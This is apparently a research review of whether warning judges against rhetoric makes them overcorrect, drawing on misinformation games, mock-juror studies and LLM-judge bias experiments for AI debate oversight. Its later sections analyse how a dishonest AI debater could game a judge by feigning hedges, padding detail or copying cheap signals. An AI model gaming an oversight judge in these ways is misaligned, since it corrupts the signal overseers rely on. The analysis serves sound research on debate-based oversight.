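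The main exception is a study of 1,002 people in India by Iyengar and colleagues, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve (0.04), and general suspicion did not clearly rise (0.10). The increase in suspicion is therefore common but not universal.

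The game's developers, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, replied with others in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that the games might make players too sceptical of real news, and added a final exercise in which players rated new headlines and learned whether each rating was right. In an experiment with just over 300 British participants, the feedback lowered trust in false items by 0.35 standard deviations a week later, compared with the game alone, and raised trust in true items by 0.47. Also telling players which manipulation technique each item used did not help further. Each test had only three true items, so the 0.47 figure is less reliable than it looks.

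Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the public versions of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. Players who marked a true headline as misleading received a warning against too much scepticism, which included the remark that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". Without feedback, both games lowered trust in real news as well as false news. Seabrooke and colleagues list modest signal detection figures for *Bad News*. In the direct comparison, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and did not clearly change without it, while general suspicion rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. The groups played in different weeks and were not randomly assigned. In two further tests with feedback, discrimination rose by 0.06 and 0.19, and general suspicion did not increase. Feedback seems to have done more to prevent excessive suspicion than to help players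 tell true headlines from false ones.

Training on examples does not always help. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tried to teach people to tell true news from fake through inductive learning, in which people learn a category from its examples. Among 282 American participants, neither this training nor the game *Bad News* detectably improved discrimination compared with no training.

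### Fact-checks, tips and alarming news

Most people see warnings about misinformation in passing. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed each of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation as a problem. Each kind had a conventional version and one the researchers had redesigned to cause less distrust. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

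In the United States, both kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false claims, by 0.35 and 0.37 on the study's scale. Conventional fact-checks, which emphasised who made the false claim, also lowered belief in true claims by 0.11, but redesigned ones, which emphasised the claim itself, had no significant effect on belief in true claims. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 and in true claims by 0.13. Only the fact-checks widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims.

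The Polish results are evidence against designing warnings to address the claim rather than the speaker. In Poland, the redesigned fact-check lowered belief in true claims by 0.16, while the conventional one had no significant effect on it. Neither improved discernment, and the conventional news coverage made it worse. In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect. In the United States, all the effects had disappeared a week later. The measure of discernment is also imperfect. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that subtracting average ratings does not fully separate discrimination from general suspicion.

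### Warnings that improve discrimination

Naming a defect that the judge can check may not be enough to improve discrimination. In the New Jersey experiment, the instruction specified at least six photographs in a line-up and the weak version had five, but the jurors still did not distinguish it from the strong one. They had to remember this detail among many others and apply it themselves.

The more successful examples did more to link the warning to specific claims or evidence. A fact-check identifies the error in a particular claim, and an expert called by one side has a reason to connect the research to the evidence in dispute. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that trial judges could read out only the parts of the instruction that apply to real weaknesses in the identification. In a debate, the opposing debater can do this by pointing to the unsupported step. This favours Irving and colleagues'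 condition that exposure should come before punishment. A standing warning about polished arguments is closer to the New Jersey instruction.

The cue also has to be more common in bad cases than in good ones. Emotional language occurs in true headlines too, so players who learned to notice it had a new reason to doubt both true and false headlines. Similarly, a judge who learned that manipulators sound confident would have a new reason to doubt honest debaters too, if they sound confident about as often. Feedback can reveal this mistake if it includes good cases the judge has rejected. In the terms of the flexible correction model, such feedback lets people test their theory of the bias.

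Mock jurors resemble debate judges more than news readers do, because they hear two opposed sides, with cross-examination, and must give a verdict. But they apply the standard of reasonable doubt, and the experiments score their verdicts against the quality of a police procedure, since an invented crime has no true culprit. News readers rate statements that are true or false, but they see a headline with no opponent to challenge it and often depend on what they already know. Most of these warnings also concern a type of evidence or source, while a distrustful debate judge is supposed to discount presentation. The closest examples of warnings about presentation involve Petty and colleagues' likable speaker and the emotional language in *Bad News*.

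Liu and colleagues' detective debates are a closer match in form, but their participants received no warning before the verdict, and each judged a single debate. A judge employed for training would read the same instruction before hundreds of verdicts, and none of the experiments with jurors or news readers reproduced that repetition.

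## Marking down confident answers and favouring short or hedged ones

Penalising one style can change who wins a two-answer debate. A judge told to beware of rhetoric is most likely to penalise confident wording and full explanations, which honest debaters also use. The harm depends on how far the weight the judge gives a cue differs from the cue's real value as evidence.

### Four ways to treat a cue

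Suppose 80% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones sound confident, and the rest sound hedged. A judge compares one correct answer with one incorrect answer. In 56% of such pairs both answers have the same style, so style cannot help. In 32% only the correct answer sounds confident (0.8 × 0.4), and in 12% only the incorrect one does (0.2 × 0.6). When the styles differ, a judge with nothing else to go on would therefore be right 73% of the time (0.32/0.44) if it chose the confident answer, 50% if it ignored style, and 27% if it chose the hedged answer.

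A real judge also has the content of the answers. The difference in style is worth odds of 8 to 3 in favour of the confident answer (0.32 to 0.12), and the judge can treat it in four ways:

- too much weight, so that it sides with a confident answer even when the content points strongly the other way;
- the right weight, so that it chooses the hedged answer only if the content favours that answer by more than 8 to 3;
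- no weight, so that it decides on content alone;
- reversed weight, so that it counts confidence against an answer.

The table applies the signal detection model to the pairs whose styles differ. The last column assumes a judge with a d′ of 1, enough to be right 76% of the time on content alone.

| Treatment of confidence | Odds the judge gives the confident answer | Accuracy from style alone | Accuracy from style and content |
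|---|---|---|---|
| Too much weight | 7 to 1 | 73% | 78% |
| Right weight | 8 to 3 | 73% | 81% |
| No weight | even | 50% | 76% |
| Reversed weight | 3 to 8 | 27% | 62% |

This judge loses about 5 percentage points by ignoring confidence and 19 by reversing the cue, compared with less than 3 from the original bias. In log odds, reversing the cue is twice as far from the right weight as ignoring it, but the loss is four times as large. A developer who wants to remove a mild preference for confidence can therefore reduce it partly or all the way to zero with a relatively small loss, but going well past zero leads to a much larger one.

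When the judge chooses between two answers, penalising confidence and rewarding hedging have the same effect. If the judge initially scores a confident answer *x* and a hedged answer *y*, then subtracts *p* for confidence and adds *q* for hedging, it compares *x* − *p* with *y* + *q*. The confident answer wins only if *x* − *y* is greater than *p* + *q*, so a penalty of 1 changes the outcome in the same way as a bonus of 1. The effects differ when the judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time. Penalising confidence then makes it reject more correct answers that are confident, while rewarding hedging makes it accept more wrong answers that are hedged.

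### When the cue is part of the evidence

Explanation differs from tone because it gives the judge something to check. Suppose a debater answers an arithmetic question and shows the working. A judge that gives explanation too much weight accepts the answer because the working is there. A judge that gives it the right weight checks the working, credits the steps that hold and marks the answer down if one fails. A judge that gives it no weight reads only the final figure and misses any error in the steps. A judge that reverses the weight treats the working as a persuasion tactic and prefers a bare number. Ignoring a confident tone did fairly little harm in the example above, but ignoring an explanation can discard most of the judge's evidence.

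*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) measured a loss of this kind. Its judges could choose either of two answers or declare a tie. In some pairs, the answers had the same content but one also displayed source labels, sentence numbers or blocks of quoted evidence. When the judges were given no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the display 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not account for the preference. Versions with source labels had the strongest effect, and the judges' stated reasons often described the answer as better supported or easier to verify.

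The researchers then wrote five prompts of increasing strictness, from a simple request for a preference to an instruction to ignore citations and declare ties. When two answers differed slightly in quality, GPT-5.5 had chosen the weaker one with citations 50.5% of the time, and the stricter prompts reduced this to zero.

The drawback appeared in 100 pairs where both answers reached the same correct conclusion. The plain answer gave a complete chain of evidence, while the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary link. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the AI judges called more of these pairs ties, in some cases well before the strictest prompt.

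These ties are evidence against reversed weight. A judge that counted citations against an answer would have chosen the plain answer, which was the better one, and scored higher. Instead, the judges seem to have discarded the reasoning along with the source labels. Zhao and colleagues also used pairs in which one answer was simply wrong, in some of which only the right answer had citations. Accuracy on the pairs with one wrong answer stayed at 93.0% or above. A strong prejudice against citations should have lowered it, although a mild one might not show when the error is so obvious.

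In a debate, a tie would give both sides the same reward, so a debater who supplied the missing link would gain nothing over one who left it out. The information was still available to the judges, because a two-step procedure recovered it. One call rewrote both answers without their citations but kept the chain of support, and a second call compared the rewritten versions. This procedure found the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

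### Confident, plain and hedged answers

There is little direct evidence that a warning can reverse a judge's preference for confident answers over hedged ones. To detect a reversal, a test must use confident wording on right answers as well as wrong ones. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes such a test, and its one experiment with a warning did not produce a reversal.

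The researchers began with 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I am certain" or "I'm not sure" to the answers without changing the content. Each answer had a plain, a confident and a hedged version, so a right answer could be paired with a wrong one in nine ways. Five judges, all now much weaker than current models, saw each pair in both orders and chose the answer they judged correct. The table gives their accuracy in four of the nine pairings.

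| Judge | Right confident, wrong hedged | Right hedged, wrong confident | Right plain, wrong confident | Right confident, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.4% | 52.2% | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.4% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.5% | 75.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.1% | 88.8% | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.3% | 95.1% | 90.9% |

Every judge favoured confident answers over hedged ones (first two columns of figures) and plain answers over confident ones (last two columns). The judges therefore marked down "I am certain" before anyone had warned them about it, and marked down "I'm not sure" even more. The researchers had inserted these phrases regardless of whether an answer was right, so the judges should have given them no weight.

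The penalty on hedging could outweigh a large difference in quality. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that fell to 22.8%. Human judges showed no such effect in a separate test. Three groups of three people each marked 100 answers against a reference answer, and their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had little reason to rely on tone, because they could see the reference answer.

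The researchers also gave Llama-3-70B a one-sentence warning that expressions of certainty or doubt in the answers "may be deceiving". Its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.9% when the right answer was confident and the wrong one hedged, and rose from 75.8% to 78.9% in the opposite case. The warning therefore reduced the advantage of confidence over hedging from 17.7 points to 13.0, leaving most of it in place.

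The judge already penalised explicit confidence relative to plain answers, and this penalty grew from 7.1 points to 9.5. Its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.9% when only the wrong answer was confident, and fell from 83.3% to 82.4% when only the right one was. A single sentence thus reduced one bias and enlarged another, because the judge had been treating confidence as better than hedging but worse than plain speech. These accuracy changes amount to about 12 and 7 of the 823 pairs, so they may be due to chance.

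Asking the same judge to reason step by step worked better than the warning. The judge relied less on tone and assessed content more accurately. Confident answers' advantage over hedged ones shrank to 5.4 points, and their penalty against plain ones shrank to 3.1. Accuracy on pairs of plain answers rose from 88.5% to 94.8%, while the warning had left it almost unchanged at 88.3%.

### Tests in which the plainer answer is always right

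Newer judges are better than older ones at choosing a hedged right answer over a confident wrong one. In tests that Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 99.0% of the time without being warned, and the two smaller judges did so 92% to 93% of the time. The table gives accuracy for the four presentation cues. In "self-critique", the judge rereads its own verdict.

| Judge | Method | Length | Citations | Confidence | Formatting |
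|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard prompt | 94.0% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | warning | 95.2% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | self-critique | 98.6% | 84.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | standard prompt | 95.0% | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | warning | 94.4% | 82.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | self-critique | 95.8% | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
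| Gemma 4 26B | standard prompt | 76.4% | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | warning | 75.4% | 74.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | self-critique | 91.6% | 65.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The other three biases concerned answer order, claims about what most people prefer, and cheerful wording. Across the three judges, the warning improved seven of these nine results and self-critique improved eight.

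Citations were the hardest cue, and confidence was among the easiest. But in every pair in the confidence test, as in the 12% in the invented example, only the wrong answer sounds confident, so a judge that counts confidence against an answer always reaches the right verdict. Claude could have scored 99.0% by ignoring confidence, by knowing the facts well enough not to rely on style, or by already distrusting certainty.

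Yin and colleagues report that self-critique did not overcorrect on citations, since it never turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. It began with 394 right verdicts out of 500, self-critique corrected 28 errors, and its final score of 84.4% equals 422 right verdicts, the sum of the two. However, overcorrection could not have produced a loss in this test, because the right answer never had the citations. The test therefore does not show how self-critique would affect verdicts on correct answers that cite a source.

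The warning turned a few correct verdicts wrong. The 62 errors it corrected for Claude should have raised the number of correct verdicts to 456, but an accuracy of 90.6% corresponds to 453. In three cases the judge must have switched from the plain, correct answer to the wrong one with invented citations, which is the opposite of overcorrection.

After the warning about formatting, the three judges' scores fell by four, three and two verdicts out of 500. These drops are not signs of overcorrection either, because a bias against formatting would have raised the scores. Chance is the most likely cause of changes this small.

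The published examples also show that the tests did not fully separate the cues. In one item from the citation test, the right answer ends with "not totally sure though", so the judge has to accept a hedge as well as the lack of a source. In the example for the confidence test, the right answer contains no hedge. A score on either test may therefore reflect several preferences.

The warnings about the other three cues are one-sided in the same way as the confidence warning. They protect short, plain and uncited answers, but none expressly forbids the judge from penalising an answer for being long, polished or well referenced.

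### Short answers and complete ones

Some judges prefer shorter answers without being told to. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

With a simple prompt, Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). One passage of the paper still describes a preference for shorter answers in all the models, but this does not match its corrected figures, which track each answer's length instead of its position on the page.

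A second set of 25 pairs tested whether the judges could recognise useful length. Soumik cut thorough answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length, so the longer versions were more complete. The judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs, and Claude did so every time. Claude's mild preference for brevity therefore did not apply to all long answers. The preference may not be real, since −0.12 on 50 pairs means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one.

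Soumik also tried several debiasing strategies and gives detailed length results for two of them. One asked the judge to reason step by step. The other combined such reasoning with a scoring rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. Under both strategies, Claude and GPT-4o switched from favouring shorter answers to favouring longer ones. Claude's score moved from −0.12 to +0.06 with reasoning and +0.14 with the combined strategy, and GPT-4o's moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28. No judge that had favoured longer answers came to favour shorter ones, and Llama's score rose from +0.44 to +0.56 under the combined strategy. The rubric awarded points for completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have helped longer answers, although step-by-step reasoning alone had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o.

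Formatting gave a similar result. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, but both stayed well above zero. These strategies are not warnings against rhetoric, so the results don't show whether a direct instruction to distrust length or formatting would reduce these preferences more.

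Developers can also correct for length after the judge has voted, by estimating how much length sways it and subtracting that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show how this can penalise good answers. Apart from a term for the order of the answers, their model of a comparison between answers *a* and *b* is

P(*a* wins) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + *c*(xₐ − x_b))

Here θ is an answer's true quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and the function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 0.5 from *c* leaves every predicted probability the same. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts whether elaborate answers win because the judge likes elaboration or because they are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and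 colleagues found that every value of *c* fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

The usual method produces an estimate anyway, because it assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. It then counts almost all of the elaborate answers' advantage as bias. Suppose an unbiased judge scores a set of answers in which the elaborate ones really are better by 0.5 on average. The method subtracts nearly 0.5 from each elaborate answer, so a terse answer now ranks above an equally good elaborate one. This is overcorrection in the strict sense, and it can happen even if the judge does not distrust elaborate answers.

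Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped when the correlation between quality and elaboration was low, but did harm when it exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The correction helped on LLMBar, a test whose wrong answers are superficially appealing, and hurt on SummEval and Nectar. When judges had to find the five best answers out of 30, the correction raised the share they found by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive judges with a strong bias. It lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias, and made no difference for the strongest real judges.

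Their preliminary checks also suggest that "length" poorly describes what sways these judges. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, but judges marked answers down for obvious padding. A general warning against long answers would target a feature that some judges already penalise, and would not address the authoritative but empty phrases that persuade them.

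### Judges trained on stylish wrong answers

The small Qwen judge that Zhou and colleagues trained on added bad responses did better on pairs with cues than on the original pairs, which is still the strongest sign of reversed weight. Two reward models, which give each response a numerical score instead of a written verdict, also did better on the pairs with cues. In the table, "ordinary" training leaves out the added bad responses.

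| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with cues | Right verdicts turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, written verdicts | ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen, written verdicts | with stylish bad responses | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, scores | ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen, scores | with stylish bad responses | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama, scores | ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
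| Llama, scores | with stylish bad responses | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Zhou and colleagues also ran the test on 18 existing judges that had not had this training. All 18 lost more correct verdicts than they gained when the cues appeared, though for one judge the difference could be due to chance. The three judges trained on stylish bad responses all gained more than they lost.

Based on estimates from the table, each judge corrected about a quarter of its original errors when the cues appeared after ordinary training. After training on stylish bad responses, the share was about 47% for the Qwen judge with written verdicts, 58% for the Qwen reward model and 60% for the Llama one. For most styles, the researchers had rewritten the pair so that the worse response gained the cue and the better one lost it, while the content stayed nearly the same. The corrections therefore fit better with judges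 counting the cue against a response than with judges merely ignoring style, since a judge that ignored style would have had little reason to change its verdict.

Zhou and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and other explanations are possible. They kept a rewritten pair only if a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the original human preference. This filter may have favoured pairs with a clear answer, which could add to the gain after training, though it would not explain why other judges found the same pairs harder than the originals.

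The effect also did not grow steadily with the amount of special training data. The written-verdict judge was more accurate on pairs with cues than on the originals by 5.3 points with one special pair for every four ordinary ones, 0.2 with two, 8.9 with three and 6.9 with four. One might expect a learned prejudice against the cues to grow more steadily. Larger amounts did harm general judging. On RMB, a broad test of agreement with known preferences, the judge's score fell from 61.6% with no special pairs to 53.2% with four for every four ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many special pairs make a judge overfit to the cues at the expense of quality.

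If the training did create a prejudice, the judge should get more ordinary pairs wrong, because the better response is often the longer or more assertive one. Accuracy on the original pairs was 1.0 to 2.6 points lower than after ordinary training. But for the two reward models, the researchers had changed the training objective as well as the data. When they varied these separately for Qwen, the special data lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9% under one objective and raised it from 74.3% to 75.5% under the other. The effect was also inconsistent on JudgeBench, a harder general test, where the special data raised the score by 2.2 points under the first objective and lowered it by 4.0 under the second.

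A direct test would rewrite the better response, instead of the worse one, to be more assertive or longer. A judge that marks down assertive or long answers would do worse on these pairs than on the original ones, whereas the same bias raises its score on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

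## Feigned hedging and other signals that can be copied

A judge that favours hedged answers rewards a few words that any debater can add. Hedges help the judge only if debaters use them more often when they are likely to be wrong.

### Sincere and feigned doubt

Hedging is sincere when a speaker voices doubt more often about claims that are more likely to be wrong. It is feigned when the speaker voices doubt to influence the judge, regardless of its own uncertainty. Sincerity in this sense is a pattern across many answers, so a judge cannot tell from a single "I'm not certain" whether the hedge is sincere.

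Language models' ordinary hedging is a real but weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without a necessary detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. At these rates, if a judge compared a right answer with a wrong one, exactly one of the two would be hedged in about 30% of pairs. The unhedged answer would be right in 72% of those pairs.

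Sincere doubt is a sign that the answer is wrong, so a judge that prefers the hedged answer because it seems honest will tend to pick the worse one. If debaters then learn to feign doubt, the same preference will do no better than chance. The judge should reward doubt that matches error, which can't be measured from a single answer.

Existing grading prompts identify hedges by their wording. The one in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) awards up to four points for phrases such as "it seems" and "in some cases", and tries to exclude empty filler. The one in *Jagged Judges* (2026) classifies an answer as hedged if it contains caveats, opposing arguments or statements of uncertainty. Neither prompt compares the doubt expressed with the model's chance of being right. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer. It estimates a model's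 confidence by comparing each assertion with other answers sampled from the same model, then matches levels of confidence to phrases based on how people usually understand them. A judge reading one debate doesn't have those other answers.

### Four hard cases

The warehouse ledger is a useful test. Alice says that it counts a delivery of timber twice, and Bob denies it.

Some debates assign the sides, so a model may have to argue Bob's case while believing Alice's. If it then says that the two lines are "probably" separate deliveries, it sounds modest but overstates its confidence. Yet if the model speaks flatly when it believes its side and hedges when it doesn't, the judge can infer from its hedges which side it believes, until training removes the difference. Such hedges are not feigned by the definition above, even if the model chose them to win.

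Bob might instead concede that he cannot tell which clerk made the entries. His doubt may be real, but the clerk's identity has no bearing on the stock total. A judge that rewards the concession as candour credits Bob for uncertainty about a point he could lose and still win the debate. The judge can check this by asking whether the verdict would change if the point went against Bob.

A model that hedges every sentence may be trying to deceive the judge, but it may also have picked up the habit in training or be unsure of everything. Whatever the reason, it hedges all its right answers and all its wrong ones, so the hedges have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge should neither penalize nor reward them.

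In the last case, Bob doesn't hedge. He answers, "No, separate deliveries." He may be brief because the matter is simple, or because a longer answer would reveal that he never compared the delivery note numbers. The judge can't tell which from the answer alone. To notice that the comparison is missing, the judge has to work out what must be true for the conclusion to hold and then check whether Bob's answer includes it.

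### The argument for imitation

The worry about copied signals rests on three premises:

1. The judge rewards a cue.
2. The cue costs a dishonest debater, meaning one that defends a wrong answer, no more than it costs an honest one.
3. Training favours whatever wins.

If all three hold, both sides adopt the cue and it stops carrying information.

It is doubtful that a judge trained to distrust rhetoric will reward hedging. Most of the judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* marked hedged answers down, and a warning reduced that penalty without turning it into a reward. A debater facing such a judge has a reason to drop its sincere hedges rather than add feigned ones. The judge loses the same information either way, because hedging can't help it tell right answers from wrong ones if the debater hedges all of its answers or none of them. Models may already tend to leave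 out hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models put decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty, and other work in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Developers can still make a judge reward hedging by instructing it to do so. A distrustful judge may also reward something else, such as plain wording or brevity.

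The second premise holds for tone and may understate the problem. Alice has a matching delivery note number, so she weakens her case when she says that the ledger "might" be wrong. Bob has little evidence to weaken, and a vague claim leaves Alice less to refute. Hedging can therefore hurt the dishonest side less. Explanations are harder for Bob, because he has to find or invent a detail that will survive checking, while Alice can copy her line numbers from the ledger. A judge that stops rewarding explanations and starts rewarding hedges replaces a cue that is hard to fake with one that Bob can fake easily.

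The third premise depends on the debaters producing the cue and on the cue changing enough verdicts for training to reinforce it. When one model plays both roles, anything it learns in one role is available to it in the other.

The harm from complete imitation depends on which cue the debaters copy. In a debate between two answers, a bonus for hedging cancels once both sides hedge, and the judge decides on content. The judge therefore loses only the information that tone used to provide, which was not much on the figures from Sadi and colleagues. Complete imitation of brevity is worse because, although the bonus also cancels, both debaters have removed evidence to earn it.

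### Signals that cost one side more

The second premise comes from an economics paper, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot observe how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Applicants study because employers pay educated workers more. Spence added that education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people need less money, time or effort to get it.

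His example has workers who produce 1 and workers who produce 2. A level of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1, so only the more productive workers study when *y\** is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive worker nets 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more productive one nets 1.25 by studying. At 0.8, everyone studies, so the employer can't tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at any *y\**.

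For a debate, let *g* be the amount by which a cue raises the chance of winning. The cue separates honest from dishonest debaters when

cost to the honest debater < *g* < cost to the dishonest debater.

Suppose a debater gains *g* = 0.20 from giving a signal. If hedging loses either side only 0.02 in force, both sides hedge. If an exact line reference takes Alice 0.05 in effort, but Bob expects to lose 0.30 by giving one because the judge may look the line up, only Alice gives one.

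Expressing doubt can be informative when the speaker gives something up by doing it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model should then abstain when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a model that is 90% sure expects a reward of 0.8 from answering, and one that is 30% sure expects −0.4. Abstaining lowers the first model's expected reward by 0.8 and raises the second's by 0.4, so "I don't know" is informative. This scheme needs an answer key. If the judge doesn't have one, a debater can say "I may be mistaken" and still give its answer, without giving anything up.

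An expression of low confidence can be useless even when it is checked against an answer key. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes models rewarded for matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. Under one scoring rule, a model in a toy guessing task gave a worthless answer with zero confidence, which was perfectly calibrated. Under another rule, the model made a real guess and stated 25% confidence. The problem did not appear when the first rule was used on questions from HotpotQA.

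Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the most informative outcome helps the receiver more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

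*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which the true value is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 3/16 above it. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report ¼, because that would put the estimate 1/16 from the sender's target, while reporting 0 would leave it 3/16 away. Exact reports are therefore not credible, although the sender may still be able to say truthfully whether the value is in the lower or upper half.

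A debater wants to win whatever the truth is, so its interests differ from the judge's. According to Wolitzky, cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the same one of two actions. There are some exceptions when the sender has several things to communicate. A seller who doesn't care which of two products a customer buys can credibly say which is better, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a debater might truthfully indicate which of its own two arguments is stronger, but it cannot use tone to credibly signal to the judge which side is right.

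These results assume that the receiver knows the sender's incentives and responds sensibly. A rational judge would ignore hedges once they had become cheap talk, but a fixed AI judge that has learned to reward hedges will keep rewarding them. Debates also contain signals that are not cheap talk. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models speakers with two channels, only one of which penalizes misreporting. A debater's tone belongs to the channel without a penalty, and a line number that the judge can look up belongs to the one with a penalty.

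### Committing to give a cue less weight

Many cues can be faked, but only with some effort. The amount of supporting detail in an answer, for example, depends partly on the strength of the case and partly on padding. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask how much weight someone should give such a cue, knowing that the weight itself will change people's behaviour. Their examples are search engines and college admissions, but the model also applies to a judge.

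Each debater has a natural level of detail, η, which is what it would supply if the judge ignored detail. The judge wants to know η because it reflects the quality of the case. Debaters also differ in gaming ability, γ, their skill or readiness at padding. If the judge gives detail a weight of β, the judge sees

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* is how easily debaters can manipulate the cue. More weight produces more padding, and the padding hides η.

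In Frankel and Kartik's main example, η and γ are unrelated and equally spread, and *m* is 1. Their formulas give the figures in the table. "Deserved weight" is the best weight for the data that debaters produce in response to the weight in the first column. The total loss is what the judge cannot learn because of padding plus what it loses by not using the deserved weight.

| Weight given | How the judge arrives at it | Deserved weight | Loss from padding | Loss from wrong weight | Total loss |
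|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | assumes nobody pads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | keeps adjusting until the weight matches the data | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | commits in advance to the best weight | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 | ignores the cue | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.30 | penalises the cue | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.62 | 1.70 |

If a judge were retrained on fresh debates until the weight it gives to detail stopped changing, that weight would settle at 0.68. Lowering it slightly barely worsens the judge's decisions on those debates, because 0.68 is the best weight for them, but it immediately reduces padding. Further reductions help more than they hurt until the weight reaches 0.59. Debaters then pad so much less that 0.74 would be the best weight for their detail, but the judge has to stay below that because using 0.74 would bring the padding back.

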